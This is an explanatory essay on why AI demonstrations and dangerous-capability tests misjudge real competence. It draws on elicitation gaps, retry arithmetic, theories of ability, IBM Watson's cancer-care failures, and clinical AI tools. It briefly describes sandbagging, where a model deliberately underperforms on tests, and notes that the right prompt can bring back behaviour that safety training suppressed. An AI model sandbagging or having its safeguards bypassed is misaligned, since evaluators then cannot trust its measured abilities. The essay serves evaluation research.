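# When AI demonstrations overstate real competence, and how tests for dangerous capabilities should allow for it

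## What does a demonstration prove?

A demonstration of artificial intelligence (AI) shows that a system succeeded under conditions the presenter chose. The system may not do as well in ordinary work, as IBM found when it took Watson from a television quiz to cancer care. Developers and governments also test AI models for abilities that could cause severe harm. These tests can overstate a model's abilities, but they can also understate them, because a model that fails a test may succeed for someone with better tools or more patience.

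Self-driving cars show how far a good demonstration can be from a working service. Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work, rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. The drive was perfect and the technology seemed very close, Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, "and then it still took a long time". He attributes the delay to a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. Over 1,000 trips, those rates mean 100 failures, then ten, then one. Waymo's co-chief executive makes a similar point in George and Dolgov's *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (2024), saying that current methods give a great demonstration almost out of the box, but the hard problems lie in the last 0.0001%. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than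 15 million miles with full autonomy. The early ride indicated fairly well where the technology was going, but not how long it would take to get there.

A passenger or a hospital needs deployable competence, which means reliable performance of a whole job with its real inputs, users and consequences of error. The deployment gap is how far performance in real use falls short of performance in a demonstration or test.

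A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators cannot carry out a real attack, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe, cheap substitutes for the harmful one. They also need elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test gets from a model and what a determined user could get. An evaluation produces a false alarm when it treats a harmless model as dangerous, and a miss when it treats a dangerous model as harmless.

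*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives a workable definition of "capability": a model's stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions. One output or one score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is not enough to establish such a pattern. A single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording, a random slip in generating the text, or a marking program that parsed the reply incorrectly.

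### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A success sets a lower bound on what a system can do under the test conditions. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that once a system has identified a class of security flaw, or manipulated people in a controlled experiment, evaluators know for certain that it can do at least that much. The bound is less reliable outside the test conditions. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standardised cybersecurity test should do about as well on new questions of the same kind, but real tasks differ from those questions, and the model may do worse on them. Barnett and Thiergart stress that it may also do much better, because real work can allow approaches that the evaluators never tried.

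Failing a test doesn't set an upper bound on what a model can do. The same model may succeed after further training, with another prompt, or with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in one test. After another team built new scaffolding for it, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance.

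By this argument, a failure to draw out an ability can't prove that the ability is absent, but it is still some evidence. Failure by a skilled team with good tools is stronger evidence than failure by a novice with a plain prompt. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that evaluators can do without an upper bound on the model's abilities if they are better than the likely attackers at drawing those abilities out, perhaps by working on versions of the model that have had no safety training. They judged that evaluations in 2024 did not meet this standard.

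A short run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, even when the set-up stays the same. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten independent tries in a row 10.7% of the time.

### One success, every success and long chains

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on how many successes someone needs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all *n* tries fail is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or about 97.2% for ten tries. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%.

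A presenter needs only one success to give a convincing demonstration. If a system works 3% of the time, a presenter who tries it 100 times in private has a 95.2% chance of getting at least one success to show. An audience that sees only that success cannot distinguish the system from one that works every time, so anyone judging a demonstration should ask how many tries came before it.

A hospital needs nearly all its cases to go right. A tool that reads 10,000 scans a year at 99% accuracy misreads 100, and somebody has to find the errors.

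Many jobs also consist of a series of steps that must all succeed. If a system succeeds at each of 20 steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job 35.8% of the time (0.95²⁰). To complete the job 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time. A system can therefore score very well on tests of single steps but usually fail at the whole job.

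Whether an attacker needs one success or many depends on the attack. Someone who probes many servers for a weakness can retry easily and needs only one success. At a 1% chance per try, about 300 tries give a 95% chance of getting in. A long sequence of laboratory work requires many successes in a row, and a failed step may waste weeks and scarce materials.

Retries can also make a chain more likely to succeed, if the attacker notices each failure right away. A second try at any failed step raises the chance per step from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance for the 20-step chain from 35.8% to 95.1%. If the error stays hidden until the end, the attacker has to start over. Three complete runs would have a 73.6% chance of at least one success, but would use three times the resources of a single run. An estimate of the danger therefore has to include the model's success rate, the resources a retry takes,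 and how easily the attacker can notice mistakes.

All these figures assume that tries are independent, but real tries seldom are. A model given the same problem twice tends to fail for the same reason both times. In the table below, the model gets ten tries at a randomly chosen task. The average success rate is 30% in every row, and only the spread of successes across tasks differs.

| How the 30% average arises | At least one success in ten tries | Ten successes in ten tries |
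|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 30% chance on each try | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| Half the tasks have a 60% chance, the other half have none | 50.0% | 0.3% |
| The model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest | 30% | 30% |

When successes cluster in this way, retries help less and unbroken runs become more likely. An evaluator who measures a single-try success rate and applies the formula for independent tries will overstate what an attacker gains by repeating the same attempt on one target. The attacker can make up some of the difference by changing the prompt, tools or target between tries. In a hospital, clustering means that a model may repeatedly make errors on the same kind of patient, and that running it again is a poor way to check its first answer.

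If the steps in a chain depend on one another, 35.8% may be too high, because an early mistake can spoil every later step, or too low, because a system that checks its own work may recover from mistakes.

### What is it for a model to have a capability?

The arithmetic is valid only if each success is an exercise of the ability in question. Philosophers have long argued over when that is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) distinguishes simple from intentional ability. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but had no control over the result. The entry also distinguishes global abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, from local ones. A tennis player who can serve only on a good court, in little wind and without distractions has a local ability. A demonstration normally establishes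 a local ability, and perhaps only a simple one if nobody knows how many tries came before it.

According to the best-known theory of ability, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The theory has well-known counterexamples. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. This person would take one if they chose to, but they cannot choose to, so they meet the theory's condition without being able to take one. Conversely, a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses does not meet the condition, yet has the ability to make such putts.

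Philosophers have since adapted the conditional to AI models. On this account, a model is able to do a task if, in some set-up (a prompt, a way of sampling its output, surrounding software), it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This use of the word implies nothing about a model's inner life.

A tester can check for trying, in this thin sense, by altering the input. Suppose a model answers 57 to the sum 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but stay the same when the tester writes "plus" instead of the sign. A model instructed to reply 57 to everything would give the same answer to both sums. A model that has memorised a published test will do well on the original questions and worse on altered ones. In the full procedure, the tester asks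 the model many questions in several set-ups, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and looks for a set-up in which the remaining attempts reliably succeed.

This view helps avoid both overestimating and underestimating a model. It doesn't treat memorised answers as evidence of a capability, or refusals as evidence that the capability is missing, since a model that refuses has not tried. On this view, safety training mostly makes a model try to produce harmful output less often, and leaves the ability in place. That would explain why users can often bring the behaviour back with the right prompt. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is also a failure to try.

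Lehrer's example of the sweets also raises an objection to this account. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt malware. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and the account would then credit it with an ability that no user could access. The account can add a requirement that some action within the model's practical reach would bring about the result, but evaluators would again need elicitation to determine how far that reach extends. Evaluators who are free to discard non-attempts may also discard real failures, so they should decide what counts as a non-attempt before seeing the results.

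Some scientists would restrict the inference from behaviour much further, because people readily see minds where there are none. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines their proposed rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Rushing restates the rule in terms of probability, so that without such a feature, learning about the behaviour should not change one's confidence in the capability. This would be a serious obstacle for a test of deception, where the claim is about what happens inside the model. It matters less for a test of whether a model can write working malware, because the malware does the same damage whatever process produced it.

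Psychologists met a version of this problem when studying infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between performance, which is what a creature does when tested, and competence, which is its underlying knowledge. (This internal competence differs from deployable competence, which is the ability to get a whole job done.) Babies' poor motor control, for example, hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, but when they watch puppet shows in which objects either rest on a surface or float in the air, they stare measurably longer at the floating ones.

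The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught it American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this failure was better evidence about a chimpanzee's capacity for language. Firestone makes a similar argument about image-recognition networks of the late 2010s. They could not reliably judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, which people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Neither the images nor the available answers put the networks at any evident disadvantage.

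People who believe a system has hidden competence can always ask for one more test. Firestone accepts that the theoretical status of the distinction between competence and performance is still in dispute, and that Nim might one day learn language with a more accommodating method. But each obstacle the testers remove leaves fewer superficial explanations for the failure. This never yields certainty, but it seems good enough for practical decisions. Testers can list the obstacles they removed (refusals, missing tools, too little time) so that others can judge a negative result by that list.

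### What did the test measure?

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) applies ordinary laboratory discipline to the same problem and recommends asking two questions of any AI safety evaluation: what did it actually measure, and what claims does that measurement support?

Her example from biology is the Western blot, which shows how much of a particular protein a sample contains. If treated cells contain less of the protein than untreated ones, the treatment may have suppressed production, or the cells may be breaking the protein down faster. The blot measures only the amount of protein, so researchers need another experiment before they can claim that the treatment suppresses production.

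AI test results can be misread in similar ways. Many people who cannot name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. A high multiple-choice score is therefore evidence that a model can select right answers, but not direct evidence that it can produce them without a list. In biology, a model may be good at finding errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols. Batalis points out that this is not direct evidence that it can help a user work out why a real experiment failed, though the two abilities may overlap.

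These limits don't make the tests bad, and a multiple-choice test can still be a sound measure of what it covers. When a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the usual remedy is another test that measures the missing part. For the planted-errors test, that would mean giving people a failed experiment and comparing how well they diagnose it with and without the model.

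## Why did Watson's quiz-show win not carry over to cancer care?

In February 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat two of the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The win was strong evidence that Watson could answer short factual questions. IBM later used the Watson name to offer hospitals advice on treating cancer, which is a different task from answering quiz questions, and doctors in several countries complained about the advice.

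Three systems carried the Watson name, and it is easy to confuse them.

| System | Job | What it drew on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz player | Give one short answer to a clue | Reference works, and past clues with known answers | Won in 2011 |
| Oncology Expert Advisor, at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston | Help outside oncologists treat patients as well as the centre's own specialists do | Medical literature, research data and patient records | Pilots inside the centre only; IBM ended support in September 2016 |
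| Watson for Oncology, trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York | Sort the possible treatments for a patient into recommended, worth considering and not recommended | Invented patients, with the treatments that Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred | On sale from about 2014; 230 hospitals used it by 2018, according to IBM |

### How the quiz player answered a clue

IBM chose the quiz partly for publicity. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides by the project's leader, lists three aims: to advance science, to be relevant to IBM's customers (including those in healthcare), and to capture the public imagination as "The Next Deep Blue". Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

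*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes how Watson worked. Watson analysed the clue, searched a large store of books, articles and reference works, and listed candidate answers. It then looked for evidence for each candidate and scored that evidence in many ways. A final component combined these scores into a confidence score for each candidate, using weights learned from earlier questions.

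Suppose the clue describes a Scottish doctor who discovered penicillin in 1928. A search might return Alexander Fleming, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, who all worked on the drug. One component checks whether each candidate is the right type of answer, in this case a doctor. Another measures how closely passages mentioning the candidate match the clue's wording. Fleming scores well on every test, so he gets a high confidence score. If no candidate scores well, Watson can skip the clue, as any contestant can.

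The quiz suited this method. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) explains that some document usually states the answer to a quiz clue outright, so the main difficulties are finding that document and extracting the answer. Each clue also has an official answer, so the engineers could mark thousands of attempts quickly, and old episodes supplied plenty of practice clues.

The engineers relied heavily on that supply. They ran Watson on test clues, sorted its mistakes into classes, estimated how much the total score would rise if they fixed each class, and wrote new algorithms for the classes worth fixing. The first complete version, at the end of 2007, performed poorly. Three years of this cycle produced a champion with more than 100 core components.

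In December 2011 Ferrucci and Brown wrote that using the same cycle in a new field would require a measurable accuracy target and enough data to train, develop and test the system. They warned that without such data, developing general algorithms would be very hard, "if not impossible". MD Anderson's project later lacked a stable target, and Watson for Oncology did not have enough data.

### From quiz clues to patients

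Some early coverage treated Watson's move into medicine as a small step. In May 2011, Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* said that diagnosing an illness wasn't much different from answering a trivia question. It relayed an Associated Press account of a demonstration in which Watson received more and more clues (blurred vision, a family history of arthritis, a home in Connecticut). Its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an eye inflammation, to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence. The task was still close to a quiz, because someone had already picked out the relevant facts and the answer was the name of a disease.

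IBM's researchers knew that real cases were harder. Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013), in *Watson*, set out the steps for adapting the system to healthcare, and the WatsonPaths team then built a new system on top of it. One of their examples is a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys. Her haemoglobin is 9 grams per decilitre and her red blood cells look normal. No single document is likely to contain the answer, so a doctor has to reason in steps:

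1. A haemoglobin of 9 is low, so she has anaemia.
2. Her red cells look normal, which narrows down the type of anaemia.
3. Kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red cells.
4. Her kidneys are failing, so the likeliest cause is a lack of erythropoietin.

WatsonPaths imitated this reasoning. It broke a case into facts, asked Watson short questions about each ("What does type 1 diabetes cause?"), joined the answers into a graph, and calculated which final answer the graph best supported. The team tested it on 500 unseen questions of the kind medical students use to prepare for exams. They compared it with Watson given the whole case at once, and with a simple text search.

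| System | All 500 questions | The 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted for medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored about 19.8%, since most questions had five or six answer choices. WatsonPaths was a real advance on Watson, but it still got more than half the questions wrong. IBM had these main results by September 2014, when *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reported them. Watson for Oncology went on sale at about the same time.

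WatsonPaths was a research system, not the product that hospitals bought, so its score doesn't measure the quality of the product's advice. The score does show how far the quiz technology had got with medical reasoning three years after the win. The exam was easier than hospital work in some ways. It listed the possible answers, exactly one of which was right, and the team left out questions that depended on images. Even on this tidy text, the software that picked out symptoms, test results and the links between them found only 65% of what it should have, and 29% of what it picked out was wrong. Lally and colleagues noted that real medical records contain large amounts of detail, much of it irrelevant.

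### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The project began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a disease of the bone marrow. It expanded to include five types of leukaemia eight months later and lung cancer two years after that.

Doctors who saw the system at work were impressed. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, a February 2017 article, repeats comments two of them made to the Washington Post in June 2015, fifteen months before the project ended. One, Koichi Takahashi, called Watson's ability to pull together a patient's history "amazing" and said it was better than his own.

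The University of Texas, which runs the centre, then published an internal audit, which the technology magazine CIO quotes. The auditors found that, as of September 2016, the system was not in clinical use and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. The agreement with IBM described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited using it to treat patients. The centre had spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). About $39 million went to IBM and $21 million to the consultancy PwC.

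Much of the audit concerns how the centre bought these services. *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* (Dworetzky, 2017) reports that only one of the seven service agreements reviewed had gone through competitive bidding. Engadget (2017) adds that the fees to IBM were just low enough to avoid a board vote, that the centre paid out of donations it had not yet received, and that payment did not depend on tangible results. These failures help explain how the centre spent so much money with so little oversight, but they don't show that the software gave bad advice. The auditors warned readers not to treat their report as an opinion on what the system could do.

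IBM made the same point in its defence, and said that Watson had reached 90% accuracy in lung cancer. That figure measured how often the system agreed with experts, according to Best Practice AI, which relays a Forbes report. IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have put the system into use. The 90% figure may well be right, but it comes from a pilot on one cancer, inside the hospital that helped build the system.

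The pilot also ran on ClinicStation, a records system that MD Anderson replaced in 2016 with a commercial one called Epic. Nobody updated the advisor to work with Epic, and without current records it could not do its job, however good its advice was. To be competent in actual use, a hospital tool must also work with the hospital's other software.

The project had technical problems too. Lynda Chin, who led it and left before it collapsed, described them to the health news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours getting Watson to extract useful information from medical records, which are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and which every doctor writes differently. The larger obstacle was that Watson had too few patients to learn from. A hospital might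 have records of 10,000 people with lung cancer, but once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to treatment, each group is much smaller.

Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, disputes that the task was simply too hard and blames poor leadership. The university's regents approved trials at other hospitals in February 2014, which left about 30 months to complete the security reviews those hospitals required. Dinsmore suspects that the hospitals refused to put confidential patient records into MD Anderson's account on IBM's servers. If that guess is right, the plan had a flaw that better software would not have fixed.

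The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that contractors were paid whether or not they finished the work in the original contracts. He replied that goals naturally shift in research, and that the incomplete records made it impossible to tell whether the project had met its revised milestones. So the poor management also meant that nobody could tell how well the system worked. Ferrucci and Brown's method depends on a fixed accuracy target, and the targets at MD Anderson kept changing. The project is therefore good evidence that an impressive pilot can be far from a working service, but weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice.

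### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

We can learn more about the advice from Watson for Oncology, because hospitals actually used it. Staff entered a patient's details and clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The system listed treatments, with recommended ones in green, those worth considering in orange and those not recommended in red. It also attached supporting medical articles.

In the quiz-show version of Watson, evidence from documents determined the answer. In Watson for Oncology, the colour-coded recommendations came from training by Sloan Kettering's doctors, and the literature search supplied background reading. This caused problems for Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea. For some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy that Kang would normally use only when the cancer had spread there.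 The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes, and Watson could not provide a reason for choosing the drug.

STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers train the system on bladder cancer. The group had to decide what it should recommend when the cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The options included removing the bladder, which the surgeon said seldom cures such patients, and more chemotherapy with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, pointed out that without evidence nobody knows whether an option belongs in the green (recommended) category. The doctors had no official answer to look up, as engineers do for a quiz clue, so they had to use their best judgement and train the system to repeat it.

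Watson's cancer system had few training cases. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) draws on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division, presented to colleagues in June and July 2017. Across eight cancers, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian to 635 for lung. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer. The patients were "synthetic", meaning doctors had invented them, and IBM had chosen the number of cases without statistical advice.

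A rough calculation shows how little 106 training cases can cover. Suppose the right treatment depends on five facts about the patient, such as the stage of the cancer and earlier treatment, and each fact can take three values. That gives 3⁵, or 243, kinds of patient. Even if every training case is a different kind, 137 kinds have no example. Software can fill such gaps if the pattern is regular, but cancer treatment has many exceptions.

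Sloan Kettering defended the invented patients, saying that the developers had started with historical cases, but that these go out of date as treatment improves, and that IBM found synthetic cases more suitable. This is a serious argument, since Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a single conference presentation. Invented cases can keep up with such changes, and some outside experts thought these cases could train the system well if they resembled real patients. Jonathan Chen of Stanford wanted someone to check that they did. IBM's marketing made it harder for customers to ask about the invented cases, because a product page from February 2017 still referred to "thousands of historical cases".

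Norden's slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a warning that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients who are bleeding seriously. Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this advice came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received it. STAT found no mention in the slides of harm to patients.

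The reply matters much more for whether Watson hurt anyone than for whether it was competent, because testing is meant to find such errors. The example doesn't show how often the system made dangerous mistakes, and STAT's article gives no rate. IBM said it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year, with improvements that included national guidelines for several cancers. Those may have fixed some of the problems described in the slides.

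### Why agreement with doctors was a weak measure

IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology was a set of concordance studies, which measure how often Watson's advice agrees with doctors' choices. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine of them from China, India and South Korea. In each study, a team of specialists chose a treatment for every patient, and the researchers checked where that treatment appeared in Watson's list. Seven of the studies gave full data, on 1,738 cases.

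| Watson's rating of the treatment the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.18% |
| For consideration | 503 | 28.94% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.55% |
| Not in Watson's list | 110 | 6.33% |

Agreement is therefore 55.18% if only the top category counts, and 84.12% if "for consideration" also counts. The abstract gives the second figure as 81.52%, for a slightly different set of 1,807 cases, but the paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 84.2%.

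A system can score higher on the looser measure just by offering more options. Suppose a cancer has six possible treatments, and the software marks two green and two orange. A doctor who picked one of the six at random would choose a green or orange treatment 67% of the time. Nobody can tell how impressive 84% is without knowing how many options the software usually offered.

An agreement study also treats the doctors' choice as the right answer. In 166 cases the specialists chose a treatment that Watson had marked in red. Either Watson wrongly rejected a good treatment, which would be a serious fault, or it correctly spotted a bad one, which would be the best reason to buy the product. Both count as disagreement, and a mistake that Watson and the doctors share counts as a success.

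How often doctors agreed with Watson varied widely between countries. In an unpublished Danish study, doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Scientific American reported rates as high as 96% for some cancers in other countries. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that Watson was worse at medicine in Denmark. Leif Jensen, who directs the hospital centre that includes the oncology department, said the system put too much weight on American studies and too little on European ones. Taiwan uses the same guidelines as the United States, and an administrator at a Taiwanese cancer centre expected the advice to be useful. The Danish team may also have used a stricter definition of agreement, but outsiders can't check this without a published paper.

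The pooled studies show a similar pattern, with specialists' choices matching one of Watson's top two categories in about 89% of breast cancer cases but only 58% of stomach cancer cases. Oncologists at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand follow Japanese rather than American guidelines for stomach cancer. Such differences partly reflect how closely local practice resembles Sloan Kettering's, and may have little to do with which treatment is better.

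The difficulty of moving a system between hospitals predates Watson. Lally and colleagues mention a 1970s system that matched experienced clinicians in Leeds but did not adapt well elsewhere. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients*, commenting on STAT's findings, advised hospitals to ask sellers for proof that a system works on the hospital's own data, under realistic conditions, before committing to it.

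None of these figures measures what happened to patients. Researchers could measure that by randomly assigning hospitals or patients to care with or without Watson, then comparing survival and side effects. When STAT investigated in 2017, IBM had not completed any study of the effect on patients. Watson's training also used the treatment preferences of Sloan Kettering's doctors rather than patient outcomes. Even if Watson had copied those preferences perfectly, it could only have spread the hospital's expertise to other places, not improved on it.

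People inside IBM knew that the evidence was weak. Norden wrote in slides that the concordance studies were designed "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden predicted that experienced customers would want proof that the product lowered costs, improved care and increased compliance with guidelines, and that it was unlikely to do any of these. But Norden warned that a rigorous study could embarrass IBM or seriously damage the business, because the company was already selling the system around the world.

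Norden, who left IBM in August 2017, was more positive in public. When STAT asked him whether IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, he replied that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, because their value is obvious. The comparison is poor because anyone can see that a parachute works, but a doctor who follows Watson's advice can't see how the same patient would have done on another treatment.

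### Useful compared with what?

Some doctors liked Watson for Oncology, and their reasons help explain why others did not. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Without it, generalists with little or no training in cancer would have treated patients unaided. If its advice was roughly what a Sloan Kettering doctor would give, it may have been a large improvement. Wrong advice was also more dangerous there, because nobody on the staff had the training to notice it. No outcome study supports the praise, which came from Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad and whose company was the Mongolian hospital's majority owner.

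At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 doctors spent a week studying its cases and an hour discussing them, and for every case it discussed there were five it could not get to. S. P. Somashekhar, a doctor there, said Watson matched the board in the vast majority of cases and took seconds. Agreement with specialists is useful to a hospital whose specialists don't have time to see everyone. In South Korea, Uhn Lee of Gachon University's Gil Medical Center said Watson gave junior doctors the data to challenge senior ones.

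Specialists with time to consider each case gained much less. When STAT's reporters visited Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them, Sujal Shah, said the background articles gave him more confidence but that he had learned nothing new. According to Norden's slides, another doctor at the hospital privately told IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." In Thailand, Bumrungrad's oncologists added their own guidelines to the system and then saw little point in having it repeat them.

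This left IBM with a difficult market, because the hospitals that most needed Watson's advice could not easily tell whether it was right, while those best able to check it had little need of it. In August 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to Slashdot's *IBM Promised Its AI Platform Watson Would Be a Big Step Forward*.

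In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed it Merative. The sale included a large database of insurance claims and a drug reference service. IBM had acquired both in 2016, when it bought the health data company Truven for $2.6 billion.

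## What else separates test results from real use?

Watson failed in cancer care for several reasons, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Researchers have studied other systems in which a single cause stands out, and measured the deployment gap in most of them. Many of these measurements are of systems from 2025 or earlier, some of which have since improved a lot.

### Bad photographs in Thai clinics

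Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Google Health trained an AI system to spot this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the eye. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system was more than 90% accurate and could give a result in under ten minutes. Thailand needed such a system because it had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and sometimes waited ten weeks for an answer.

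In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to learn how a Google system for screening eye photographs would fit into their work. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed their eyes were healthy. The system also needed the internet, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited them to ten patients in two hours.

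An accuracy figure usually leaves out the photographs that a system rejects. If a system reads 80% of photographs and gets 95% of those right, only 76% of patients get a correct answer that day (0.80 × 0.95). A stricter quality threshold may improve the accuracy figure, but more patients then go home without a result.

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says that Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside medical records and fewer patients had to travel unnecessarily. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It found 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases, while regional retina specialists who checked the same images found 84.8%, with almost the same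 rate of false alarms.

The system has now provided more than a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, according to Hassidim and Chou (2026) in *Google Research at The Check Up*. It still rejects many photographs, though. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 images, keeping only those on which three human graders could agree. The system caught 97.0% of severe cases among the gradable images. But it rejected 20.9% of all the images, while the human graders found only 13.1% unusable. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60. The Indian clinics allow for this by taking up to three photographs of each eye, and widening the pupil with drops if none is usable.

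### A sepsis alarm at other hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The usual measure of such a model is its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

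*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom 843, about one in eight, had sepsis. Doctors had already spotted many of those cases. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, were for sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

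Part of the difference between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, but such a warning is of little use to them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores the model gave after a doctor had stepped in. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

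Epic replied that Michigan had set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which its system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis. Epic is right that the threshold affects the number of alerts, but the AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, and a higher one would have missed even more patients.

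Performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from another study, which covered nine hospitals and in which the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

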